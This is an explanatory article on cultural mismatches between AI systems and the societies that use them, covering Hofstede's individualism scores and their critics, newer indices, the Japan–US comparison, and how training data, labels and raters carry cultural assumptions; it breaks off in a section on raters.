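# Cultural mismatches between AI systems and the societies that use them, and the dispute over individualist and collectivist values

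## What it means for an AI system to clash with a culture

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain assumptions about how people live, speak and make decisions. Companies in a handful of countries develop most of these systems, and people in nearly every country use them, so the assumptions sometimes conflict with local ones. Many researchers describe this as a conflict between individualist systems, which put personal choice first, and collectivist societies, which give more weight to family and community. Others think this description rests on poor measurements or stereotypes whole nations.

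Advice about marriage is a simple example. A person writes to a chatbot about a match that their family strongly favours. The prospective spouse is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the writer feels no emotional connection. The relatives, who have already begun making plans, say that feelings grow after commitment. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma to three leading language models and found that their replies tended to favour the writer's own wishes over the family's. Such advice rests on the assumptions that the decision belongs mainly to the person getting married and that their present feelings are a good guide. Many people would agree, but many others would think the advice reflects a misunderstanding of what marriage is.

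Culture here means the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and that change as they interact. This is close to the working definition in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024), a survey of 127 publications in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language. One society can have many cultures. *Global AI Cultures*, in Communications of the ACM, cites the critic Raymond Williams, who wanted to speak of "cultures" in the plural because social and economic groups within a nation have their own.

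Who chooses a spouse can vary widely within one country. *Arranged and non-arranged marriages have similar reproductive outcomes in Nepal* found that, among 1,298 women, parents or relatives had chosen the husband in 36.9% of cases, the woman herself in 39.6%, and both together in 23.5%. *The impact of market integration on arranged marriages in Matlab, Bangladesh* found that all but 5.8% of nearly 1,600 marriages in that rural area were fully arranged. Individualist and collectivist ideals can also coexist in one person. Young adults in India increasingly want a partner who suits them individually, according to *Romantic ideals, mate preferences, and anticipation of future difficulties in marital life*, while matrimonial advertisements still sort candidates by caste.

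Research on AI rarely captures this variety. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined the word. Instead, 37 used a geographical region as a stand-in for culture, 35 used a language and 17 used both. Adilazuarda and colleagues explain what is missing with a distinction from anthropology. A thin description reports from outside what people of some type believe or do, while a thick description adds those people's own account of why. "Families in Matlab arrange marriages" is a thin description, and a model could learn it without learning what the arrangement means to the daughter, her parents or her neighbours.

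Countries, languages and value surveys are still useful as stand-ins for culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), which synthesizes more than 50 papers, recommends treating them as partial evidence about a culture. It also warns that a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle the norms of the people who speak it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) goes further and argues that culture is a process, which no collection of facts about a people can capture.

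### How culture enters a system, and the harm a mismatch can do

Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, all at Google, set out the problem in general terms in a short position paper, *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argue from examples and report no experiment. They look at worldviews, beliefs and social practices that vary widely between nations and regions, leaving out other kinds of culture, such as a company's.

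Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that culture enters an AI system during both development and use. During development, it enters through data, since text and images from the web record the habits of the people who produced them, and through developers, who decide how to label the data, what counts as knowledge and what goal the system should pursue. In use, culture shapes what people expect of the system and how they interpret its output. Whether a remark is offensive, what a gesture means and which images are taboo all vary from place to place, so a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still fail. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the term *cultural incongruency* for the breakdown that occurs when the cultural assumptions built into a system conflict with the norms and expectations of the people around it.

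They describe five kinds of harm. *Cultural barriers* arise when a system works worse for some cultures than for others, often because of gaps in its training data. A vision system might fail to detect a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower, in a photograph.

Other harms arise because developers have to sort the world into categories, and a system can then apply those categories to people who sort it differently. The paper calls this *imposing hegemonic classifications*. It gives the example of testing language models for racial bias with identity terms such as "African American", which fit the United States but miss the kinds of discrimination found elsewhere. Adilazuarda and colleagues noticed the same problem in research on culture itself, where the choice of groups to study follows Western debates about diversity and tends to leave out caste.

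*Safety gaps* occur when protections designed for one place fail in another. A content filter may miss a local slur. A pedestrian detector trained on Western streets may work badly in cities of the Global South, where people cross the road in different places and a car horn means something different. *Violating cultural values* means producing output that breaks a norm important to a community, such as text that mixes sacred words with profane ones, which most outsiders would see nothing wrong with.

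The last harm, *cultural erasure*, occurs when a system omits, trivialises or simplifies a people's knowledge, history or identity. The paper's example is an image generator that draws a mosque when a user asks it to symbolise Islam, although the word also has political, historical and artistic meanings. The paper treats erasure as especially serious in pre-trained models, because other developers build on them and inherit the simplification. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, 2025) later developed the idea into measures of how much and how well a model represents different cultures. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how training shapes models, still lists erasure as an open problem because researchers lack a systematic way to find out which cultures models are most likely to erase or distort, let alone to predict it before release.

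The five categories overlap, and they range from failing to recognize an object in a photograph to failing to detect a pedestrian. The marriage advice fits them only loosely. It is closest to a violation of cultural values, but the reply may contain nothing offensive, and the person who asked may welcome advice that the family resents. Several of the harms affect a community or its way of life, while others affect the individual user, so an answer could harm the community without harming the person who asked.

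Prabhakaran and colleagues make their whole case without the individualist–collectivist scale. A spear-thrower, a car horn and a mosque have no obvious position on it. One can therefore accept that AI systems clash with cultures and still reject the scale as a way of describing how.

### Individualism, collectivism and the self

The scale from individualism to collectivism comes from the comparative study of cultures. Individualism is a pattern of values in which ties between people are loose and personal goals and choices come first. Collectivism is a pattern in which people belong to close groups, such as the extended family, that protect them and expect loyalty in return. The best-known country scores come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede and his colleagues.

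In an individualist society, people expect one another to make their own choices. In a collectivist society, a person knows their place in life, which society determines. In *The 6D model of national culture*, Geert Hofstede compares people in the first to atoms flying around in a gas and people in the second to atoms fixed in a crystal. He also points out that individualism does not mean selfishness and collectivism does not mean warmth. For example, an affectionate family may let its children choose their own spouses, and a cold one may choose for them.

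In psychology, *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) draws a related distinction between independent and interdependent views of the self. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from others and from their surroundings, and they understand their actions in terms of their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. People with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to others, and their actions depend heavily on what they believe the others in a relationship think and feel.

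The distinction helps explain why the marriage dilemma divides people. For people with an independent sense of self, a lack of feeling is an important fact about who they are, and ignoring it would be a kind of dishonesty. Markus and Kitayama describe people with an interdependent sense of self as treating such inner states as tied to the situation and sometimes unreliable. On that view, "feelings grow after commitment" is a sensible prediction, and the writer's present indifference matters much less to the decision. Markus and Kitayama present these as general tendencies of a whole culture. Individuals vary, and the typical American view may fit White middle-class men best.

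The remaining term, WEIRD, stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) apply it to the societies that supply most of the subjects in behavioural science. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. Their review found that people from these societies are often unusual compared with everyone else. AI researchers have since used the term for the people who produced much of the data used to train AI systems. Henrich and colleagues explicitly decline to place populations along a single continuum or to give one explanation for the differences, so "WEIRD" is not just another word for "individualist".

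### Four claims that can come apart

Arguments about individualist AI often fail to separate four claims: that societies differ on the individualist–collectivist scale, that AI systems are at the individualist end of it, that a gap between a system's values and its users' values harms people, and that designers should close the gap. Each claim can be true even if the others are false, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

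Psychologists disagree about whether societies differ in this way. Matsumoto, in *Culture and self* (1999), concluded that the evidence severely challenged Markus and Kitayama's account of national differences. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, in *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (2016), surveyed 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found some of the predicted differences. But a simple contrast between independence and interdependence could not describe their results. They needed seven dimensions, and cultural groups stressed different ways of being both independent and interdependent. Even if the sceptics are right and countries barely differ on the scale, AI systems could still be strongly individualist, and would then differ from people in Ohio about as much as from people in Gujarat.

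An AI system may not have a fixed position on the scale between individualist and collectivist values. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in two languages. Its answers were more interdependent in Chinese and more independent in English. The Chinese company Baidu's model ERNIE showed the same shift, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute that the language of a prompt reveals deep-seated cultural patterns in a model. If Lu and colleagues are right, though, any description of where a model sits on the scale needs to specify the language.

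A gap between a model's advice and a country's values does not by itself show harm. Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with average answers to a values survey in each country, and acknowledges that this does not measure what users there want. In the marriage case, someone whose relatives have begun planning a wedding may turn to a chatbot precisely because everyone at home says the same thing. Assuming that this person wants the answer most of their compatriots would give is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what a person is like from a group average.

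Harm can also occur where nobody has shown a cultural gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (2026) describes a schoolteacher in Gujarat, India, who had been quarrelling with his wife for six months over employment. After consulting AI tools, he allegedly began recording their arguments and seeking a divorce. The couple reconciled after counselling from a women's helpline. Poor advice from a source that has heard only one side of a quarrel could do the same damage anywhere, so the case does not establish that individualist values in the AI tools caused the harm.

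Even clear evidence of harm would not settle what designers should do. They could shift a model towards the local majority, have it ask what the user cares about, or have it lay out several views of the problem. Shifting towards the majority would serve most families in Matlab but fail the few who marry differently. Communications of the ACM warns against both universalism, which treats AI as if it came from nowhere in particular, and cultural essentialism, which treats a culture as one fixed set of traits that all its members share. A designer who tries to correct for universalism by adjusting a model to each country risks essentialism. One might also think designers should act even without evidence of harm, because communities deserve a say in the systems they use. Prabhakaran and colleagues want more communities involved in development, but they do not aim to build a perfectly culturally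 competent system, because culture keeps changing. They leave open whether even a "culturally cognizant" one is desirable.

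## How individualism and collectivism are measured, and how well

Geert Hofstede's country scores, which many AI researchers use as a yardstick, come from surveys about work that IBM gave its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede ran personnel research for IBM in Europe for part of that period, and he later analysed about 117,000 of the questionnaires. These covered 72 countries and 20 languages, according to *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, a study that used the scores to predict coronavirus deaths. IBM ran the surveys to learn about morale, and *Cultures and Persons* points out that Hofstede had to work with the company's questions, which were not based on a theory of how cultures differ.

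### From a staff survey to a country score

Hofstede first averaged the answers within each country, making the country his unit of analysis. He then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and summarizes each group in a single score. According to *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, he applied it to 14 questions about work goals and extracted two factors. He called the first individualism. Staff in high-scoring countries gave relatively more weight to personal time, freedom in how they did the job, and challenging work, while staff in low-scoring countries gave relatively more to training, good physical working conditions, and the chance to use their skills.

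The second factor became masculinity versus femininity, which roughly contrasts competition and success with cooperation and quality of life. Hofstede built two more dimensions from other survey questions. Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. The last two of the six dimensions came later, from other data. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) traces long-term orientation to a survey that Michael Harris Bond's team developed with Chinese academics. Indulgence versus restraint came from Michael Minkov, a Bulgarian researcher who worked with Hofstede for years and later broke with him over individualism.

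The quality of the data varies a good deal from country to country. Hofstede's 1980 book covered 40 countries, each with at least eight respondents in at least four of seven occupational groups. He later relaxed that rule and added ten more countries, with samples of 56 to 132 people. The remaining scores in the current list of 76 countries and regions come from later replications or experts' estimates.

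Researchers who want to produce new scores use the Values Survey Module (VSM), which Hofstede and his colleagues wrote for the purpose. Four of its 24 questions determine individualism. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people to imagine an ideal job and to rate how important various features of it would be, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, a study that gave the questionnaire to language models, reproduce the formula from the official manual:

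Individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

Here m01 is a country's mean answer on having enough time for personal or home life, m04 on job security, m06 on doing interesting work, and m09 on having a job that family and friends respect. Since 1 is the top rating, a *low* mean indicates high importance. The first bracket is therefore positive when people care more about free time than about security, and the second when they care more about interesting work than about what their family and friends think of the job. C is a constant that researchers choose to bring the scores into the range 0 to 100. It is the same for every country in a study, so it doesn't affect the gaps between countries' scores.

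Two invented countries show how the arithmetic works:

| Mean answer | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for personal life (m01) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Job security (m04) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Interesting work (m06) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Job that family and friends respect (m09) | 2.4 | 2.1 |

For country A the formula gives 35(0.1) + 35(0.7) = 28, and for country B it gives 35(−0.4) + 35(0.2) = −7. With a constant of 40, A scores 68 and B scores 33. A looks individualist and B collectivist, although their mean answers differ by at most 0.3 on a five-point scale.

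The score is this sensitive because the formula multiplies every difference by 35. If country A's mean answer about family respect fell from 2.4 to 1.9, its score would drop by 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 points, to 50.5. The manual allows samples as small as 20 people per country, provided the study covers at least ten countries. In a sample of 20, ten people answering one point lower on that question would produce the same drop.

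One advantage of the subtraction is that it corrects for the tendency of some populations to call everything important, provided this lowers all four means by the same amount. It does not correct for differences that arise when people in one country favour the ends of the scale and people in another favour the middle.

It is doubtful whether the VSM measures the same thing as the IBM surveys did. Only one of the six IBM items that Komisarof and Akaliyski list for individualism, the one on personal time, reappears in the VSM in nearly the same words. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested the 2013 version's individualism scale and two of its other scales in 57 countries, and the scores correlated only weakly with existing country scores. A gap between a new VSM score and a number from Hofstede's list may therefore come from the change of questionnaire.

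### Why a country's score does not describe its people

According to the instructions on Hofstede's website, the *Values Survey Module* should be used only to compare matched samples from two or more societies. It should not be used to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or as a personality test. The reason is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of judging any one member of a group by the group's average.

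Suppose people in two countries rate, from 0 to 10, how much say parents should have in the choice of a spouse. The average is 6 in the first country and 5 in the second, and in both the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A large survey would easily detect this difference. But the two curves overlap by about 80%, and 31% of people in the first country fall below the second country's average. If one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the second would favour parental say more strongly about 36% of the time. A chatbot that inferred its users' views from their nationality would often be wrong, even with perfect data on the averages.

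The fallacy has a second, less obvious form. Answers that correlate across countries may not correlate across the people within them. For example, countries where workers prize job security might be the ones where they care least about interesting work, because security is more pressing in a poor economy. Within each of those countries, the people who care most about security might also care most about interesting work, because work matters more to them. Adding the answers into an individualism score would then make sense for comparing countries but not for comparing people.

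Hofstede did not find his national dimensions when he looked for them among individuals. Minkov built two national dimensions from 14 questions, but when he and his colleagues analysed the same questions among individual Americans, the answers fell into four groups, none of which matched either dimension. Hofstede did not consider such a mismatch a problem. He wrote that cultures "are not king-size individuals". The psychologists Fischer and Poortinga disagree, because a dimension with the same structure at both levels would be simpler and could help explain how societies shape their members. Komisarof and Akaliyski think researchers who find a mismatch should at least try to explain it. If Japan has an individualist society, as the newer scores suggest, and Japanese people have an interdependent sense of self, as other psychologists maintain, researchers need to explain how that society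 produces that sense of self.

National averages also hide differences between groups within a country. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that women and young, educated and urban people tend to express more individualist values. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that grew up around Hofstede's work, gives Italy a middling individualism score of 53 on its *Country Comparison tool* website. Its accompanying text describes an individualist north and centre and a more collectivist south, so the score may not fit many Italians well.

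### Hofstede's critics and his replies

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known critique in 2002. He objected mainly to generalizing from IBM's employees to whole nations. He argued that differences between employees' answers in two countries reveal national culture only if we assume that everyone in a nation shares one culture, which is what Hofstede needed to show. Hofstede replied the same year that his samples did not have to represent their nations as long as they were equivalent to one another. Because IBM's employees did similar jobs for the same employer, he argued, nationality was the obvious explanation for any remaining differences.

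The reply is partly right, because matching people by job removes one source of confusion. But it works only if an IBM job carried the same social position in every country. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that middle-class employees were close to average in France but in roughly the top 5% of the population in India. Comparing the two groups therefore reflects differences in social position as well as nationality.

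Hofstede also rejected the complaint that his data are too old. He thought that countries change in parallel, so the old scores still show their relative positions even as the whole world becomes more individualist. Komisarof and Akaliyski doubt that change has been so even over half a century. They also list other faults on which scholars now largely agree. The most basic is that hardly any of Hofstede's questions ask about ties between people, although he defined individualism by how loose those ties are. For example, a wish for good ventilation and lighting at work counts towards collectivism but has no clear connection with loyalty to an extended family.

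In 2008, Galit Ailon took another approach, reading Hofstede's book in the light of its own assumptions about values. She found inconsistencies in both the theory and the method. Her analysis is a warning that the culture of the person who designs a scale may shape what it measures. The history of Hofstede's fifth dimension, long-term orientation, gives that warning some support, since the dimension emerged only after Chinese scholars had helped to write the questions. Hofstede replied to Ailon too, and the exchange continued.

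In his 2002 reply, Hofstede recalled writing "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" in large letters for each new class of students. He said that values and dimensions did not exist either, but were constructs that researchers should use only as long as they help explain and predict behaviour. This answers the objection that nobody has ever observed a cultural dimension, but it also means that rival measures can prove better than his by explaining and predicting more. His individualism scores have not done well by that test. Minkov's newer scores correlate more strongly than Hofstede's with the rule of law and political freedom, which both men expected individualism to predict.

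Other critics asked whether individualism and collectivism are opposites. In *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) pooled questionnaire studies of the two and treated each as a separate quantity, so that a person could value independence and also feel a strong duty to a group. European Americans were more individualist and less collectivist than other people overall, but they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Korean people. Among Asian groups, only Chinese respondents were both much less individualist and much more collectivist than European Americans. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single scale that has America at one end and East Asia at the other.

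The results from Vignoles and colleagues support the same conclusion. They found seven dimensions of selfhood, and the United States and Japan were each above the sample average on some and below it on others.

### The new scores

Minkov set out to replace Hofstede's index. Minkov and colleagues (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension*, used a survey of 52,974 people in 56 countries, chosen to represent their national populations. MediaCom, an advertising agency, paid for the survey. For each of seven pairs of opposed statements, respondents could choose either statement or a position in between. In one pair, the individualist option was to let people break useless laws, and the collectivist option was to make everyone follow all laws strictly. Other pairs concerned religious rules, arguing with equals, wanting to be a boss, and fame. Minkov and Anneli Kaasa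 later added 47 countries using three questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of national populations. These asked whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable.

Minkov's revision removed some oddities in Hofstede's ranking, which had put India above Greece and Argentina for individualism, and Portugal below Mexico. The new ranking places these countries close to others with a similar history and level of wealth. Across 58 countries, the old and new scores correlate at .75, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on relative positions, so they are clearly related but far from interchangeable.

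Minkov's items have their own weaknesses. Minkov and colleagues count punctuality as individualist, reasoning that a punctual person respects the interests of outsiders, but they admit that this part of the measure is "not strongly convincing". They also count a desire for fame as collectivist, though fame could just as well be a personal ambition. The most individualist country in the world is the Netherlands according to the seven pairs of statements, but Sweden according to the WVS questions.

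A deeper disagreement is about how individualist the United States is. Minkov and colleagues argue that its weak welfare system is a sign of collectivism, because people without state support have to rely on relatives and other close groups, while a universal welfare state treats everyone as an individual. Many Americans would see the same facts as evidence of self-reliance. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe both readings and warn against assuming that an institution means the same thing everywhere.

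The consultancy behind the country tool adopted the new individualism scores on 16 October 2023. The table compares Hofstede's original scores with the consultancy's current ones and with an index published in 2025. The three columns use different scales, so comparisons are useful only between countries within a column.

| Country | Hofstede's original | The Culture Factor, current | 2025 index |
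| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 91 | 60 | 62 |
| Australia | 90 | 73 | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 76 | 69 |
| Italy | 76 | 53 | 56 |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | 60 |
| Argentina | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Turkey | 37 | 46 | 37 |
| Uruguay | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| Kenya | 27 (East Africa) | 4 | 41 |
| Venezuela | 12 | 26 | 47 |

Several of the older figures also appear in AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a handout from a student exchange organisation. Tables like this one put the United States and Japan 45 points apart, while the consultancy's website puts them two points apart, with Japan ahead. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* offers two possible explanations for the fall in the American score. One is that inequality has risen in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden. The other is that IBM's American sample consisted mostly of white employees,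 who still score higher than Hispanic Americans, in which case the original figure was too high. The company also cautions that a score means nothing on its own, since a country is individualist only in comparison with another.

People dispute which of these versions is official. The Culture Factor no longer has the right to use Hofstede's name. His son, Gert Jan Hofstede, keeps the old numbers on a separate website, where he sets out his objections in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*. He considers Minkov's individualism a different concept from his father's, and thinks it should not have the same name or appear in a chart with his father's other dimensions. He adds that few observers would call Japanese culture more individualist than American culture. He is right that the two measures cover different things. His appeal to observers' opinion is weaker, because his father's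 work helped to form it. Komisarof and Akaliyski counted 40 mentions of Japan in the elder Hofstede's 2001 book, nearly all of them linking the country with collectivism, even though its individualism score was slightly above the median.

Many researchers still use the old scores. *The Relevance of Culture* (2026), a study of political trust, combines them with World Values Survey data and defends them on the grounds that they have been repeatedly replicated. Replications support the claim that countries differ along something like this dimension, but they provide much less support for the exact position of any one country.

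Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, then tried to settle the matter with the third index in the table. Minkov is a co-author, so this is a second attempt by partly the same team. It uses nationally representative data from the WVS and its European counterpart, covering 102 countries and territories with about 88% of the world's population. Individualism here has three parts: freedom rather than conformity, tolerance rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination. Japan and the United States differ by 2.2 points out of 100. Harris (2025), in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, the University of Sussex's announcement of the study, reports that, by this index, Hofstede's scores made the West's English-speaking countries look 27 points too individualist and East Asian societies 22 points too collectivist.

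Akaliyski and colleagues also found that people in individualist societies are no more selfish or competitive than people elsewhere. They report that the index is internally consistent, stable over time and in line with other known facts about societies. A preprint of *Individualism-Collectivism* describes a test against 28 such indicators, on which the index did better than Hofstede's. Some of that success follows from the definition, because the indicators include liberal democracy, press freedom and gender equality, and an index made up of freedom, tolerance and equality should correlate with those. The index's questions cover attitudes to homosexuality, casual sex and religious services, and the qualities people want in children. It is a careful measure of how liberal a society's values are, which is related to family obligations, such as what a daughter owes her parents, but does not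 measure them directly.

### Are Japanese people more collectivist than Americans?

Japanese psychologists questioned their country's reputation for collectivism long before the new scores appeared. In 1999 Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States. Fourteen did not support the common view that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans, and they judged that the remaining study had little to do with collectivism in the ordinary sense. In the Sussex announcement, Vignoles calls Japan's collectivist image a stereotype that Japanese scholars trace to the Second World War.

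Some researchers reply that questionnaires are a poor way to settle this. When people rate themselves, they tend to compare themselves with those around them. A Japanese respondent who avoids conflict about as much as the neighbours do may choose the middle of the scale, and so may an American who argues far more. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002, and it could hide a real difference between the two countries. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Thomas Talhelm works, he and his co-researchers think that collectivism lies in the responsibility people feel towards close friends and family, and that surveys have produced odd results because they miss it. But if researchers reject every measure on which Japan does not look collectivist, no evidence could count against the belief that it is.

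Whether a society is classed as individualist or collectivist depends largely on which groups are counted. Scholars who see Japan as individualist point out that the extended family is weaker there than in China or Korea. Those who see it as collectivist point to companies and university clubs, which people join by choice but which can demand great loyalty and conformity. The Culture Factor's description of Japan shows how hard the evidence is to classify. It treats loyalty to a company as individualist because the employee chose the company, but refers to Japan's "mild collectivism" under another heading.

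Komisarof and Akaliyski never agreed on how collectivist Japan is. Komisarof, an American who has lived and worked there for 27 years, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States. Akaliyski, an Eastern European who spent two years there, finds it far more individualist than its reputation suggests. The evidence justifies dropping Japan and America as the standard pair of opposites, but it does not show that the two societies are alike, because similar total scores can reflect different combinations of values. Akaliyski's research found that East Asian societies put relatively more weight on secularism and personal autonomy, and Western ones on gender equality and individual freedom.

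### Other ways of mapping cultures

Hofstede's system is one of several. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011), who used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's values survey, name three other frameworks as perhaps the best known: Hofstede's, the GLOBE project and Ronald Inglehart's work with the WVS.

Schwartz asked people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. His closest counterpart to individualism is autonomy, in which people express their own ideas and feelings. Its opposite is embeddedness, in which they find meaning through their place in a group. GLOBE, a large international study of leadership, surveyed managers and divided collectivism in two. In-group collectivism is loyalty to families and organisations, while institutional collectivism is how far a society rewards collective action. In-group collectivism is more relevant to the marriage dilemma, where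 relatives press for a match.

Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and a say in decisions. Both axes overlap with individualism, though neither is called that. The two axes make the position of the United States easier to understand. Inglehart and Wayne Baker described it as a deviant case, with much more traditional values than any equally prosperous society.

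The supplementary materials to Akaliyski and colleagues' paper compare five measures across 37 countries. Hofstede's scores correlate with the other four measures at .70 to .79, while those four (Minkov's, GLOBE's, Schwartz's and a combination of indices from the WVS) correlate with one another at .81 to .92. All five therefore broadly agree, but Hofstede's agrees least with the rest. His data are older than the others, so part of the gap may reflect real changes in the countries.

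The alternative measures mostly agree with the revision on Japan and the United States, and none shows a gap close to Hofstede's 45 points. GLOBE found Japan slightly more collectivist than the United States in its in-group practices, while Schwartz's measure puts Japan slightly higher on autonomy. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the United States is slightly higher on self-expression and Japan is considerably more secular.

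The newer measures also rank the broad regions similarly. North-western Europe is the most individualist part of the world, and the most collectivist countries are in Africa, the Middle East and South and Southeast Asia. East Asia is in between, though its countries differ. On the Institute for Futures Studies' *Individualism* map of the 2025 index, Japan scores 60, Taiwan 55, China 49 and South Korea 48, the same as South Africa.

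Individual countries can still score very differently on different measures. The Culture Factor gives Kenya 4 and Turkey 46, which makes Kenya one of the most collectivist societies and Turkey a moderate case. On the 2025 index, Kenya has 41, slightly above India's 39 and Turkey's 37. A study that compares an AI system's answers with "Kenyan values" could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which of these two recent tables it used.

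## Where cultural assumptions enter: data, raters and training

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns language and facts about the world. In post-training, they adjust how it answers, mostly using ratings of its replies, and then they test it. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the world's cultures are missing from every stage. They also attribute this to companies expecting more profit from rich countries and major languages, and to a few countries dominating AI research.

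If they are right, the gaps can hide one another. A model trained mostly on Western text can satisfy mostly Western raters and then pass tests that Western researchers wrote. But their paper sets out a vision and reports no experiment, and it illustrates each gap with an invented story. In one, an educational tool fails in Indian villages because its makers had judged it by individual achievement while India is "collectivist". That treats a national label as a fact about how particular children learn, which is the ecological fallacy again, though the rest of the argument does not depend on the label.

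The evidence is much stronger for post-training than for the other stages. Researchers have run controlled experiments on post-training, while most of the evidence on training text, raters and tests is descriptive.

### The training text

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of web pages. Developers add books, computer code and other selected sources, but they usually keep the details of the mix private, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

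The best-known figures on the languages in training data are now old. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on data that was 89.7% English and about 2% other human languages, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). Most of the rest was computer code. For Llama 3, Meta raised the share of other languages to 8%. OpenAI never published the figures for GPT-4.

For newer models, researchers have to estimate the language mix of the training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes one method, which is to have each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and identify the language of each. This assumes that languages appear in a model's output in about the same proportions as in its training data. Post-training could change the proportions in the output, for example by making a model more likely to write in English.

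Language is also a poor guide to country, since English text may come from Lagos, Delhi or Chicago. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) infers that much of the text behind the major commercial models is American, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines six widely used collections of training text for a bias towards American English. No method of sampling the web can capture people who aren't on it. Mihalcea and colleagues estimate that 37% of the world's population has little or no internet access, and some communities rarely write their language down.

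All this plausibly affects a model's values, but a lopsided mix of text does not prove it. A clean test would train otherwise identical models on different mixes and compare them, which is very expensive. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) used a cheaper method, tracing what models write about 110 cultures (in practice, countries and territories) back to their training text. Tracing can suggest where a phrase came from but cannot show what the model would have written if trained on different text.

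The evidence is stronger for image recognition. Mihalcea and colleagues cite work in which adding even small amounts of diverse data improved performance. This supports a causal link between data and the ability to recognise unfamiliar objects, which is easier to establish than a link between data and moral outlook.

### Labels and categories

Many systems also learn from labels that people attach to data. ImageNet, the classic example, is a collection of labelled photographs from 2009 that became a standard for training and testing vision systems. Its makers did not design the labels with cultural variety in mind. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine a Nigerian shopkeeper who sells African bath sponges online and finds only one like hers among a hundred image results for "sponge". Every picture is labelled accurately, but a system trained on them learns a narrow idea of what the word covers.

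Since then, AI models have taken over some of the labelling. This removes the need for a fixed, handmade list, but Mihalcea and colleagues point out that these models were trained on Western data, so the older distinctions can carry over.

The meaning of a word depends on who says it to whom. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". Social media platforms have censored it as harmful, although people also use it for someone who died of an illness. Classifiers have also flagged "queer" as hate speech when gay people used it about themselves.

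Categories of people also transfer poorly between societies. The same article quotes the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who had never needed to think of herself as Black in Nigeria, where she was Igbo and Roman Catholic. Adding photographs from more countries may not make a dataset less Western if tourists took them or museums supplied the captions. These well-chosen examples show that the problem exists, but they do not measure how common it is.

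### Who rates, and how raters disagree

Developers need people to judge whether a comment is offensive, whether an answer is safe, or which of two replies is better. Many hired them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A 2018 study cited by Mihalcea and colleagues found that 75% of workers there were in the United States and 16% in India. An early and influential set of ratings from the AI company Anthropic contains about 169,000 comparisons, all in English, made by 115 people. Later projects recruited raters far more widely, but the older ratings shaped a generation of models.

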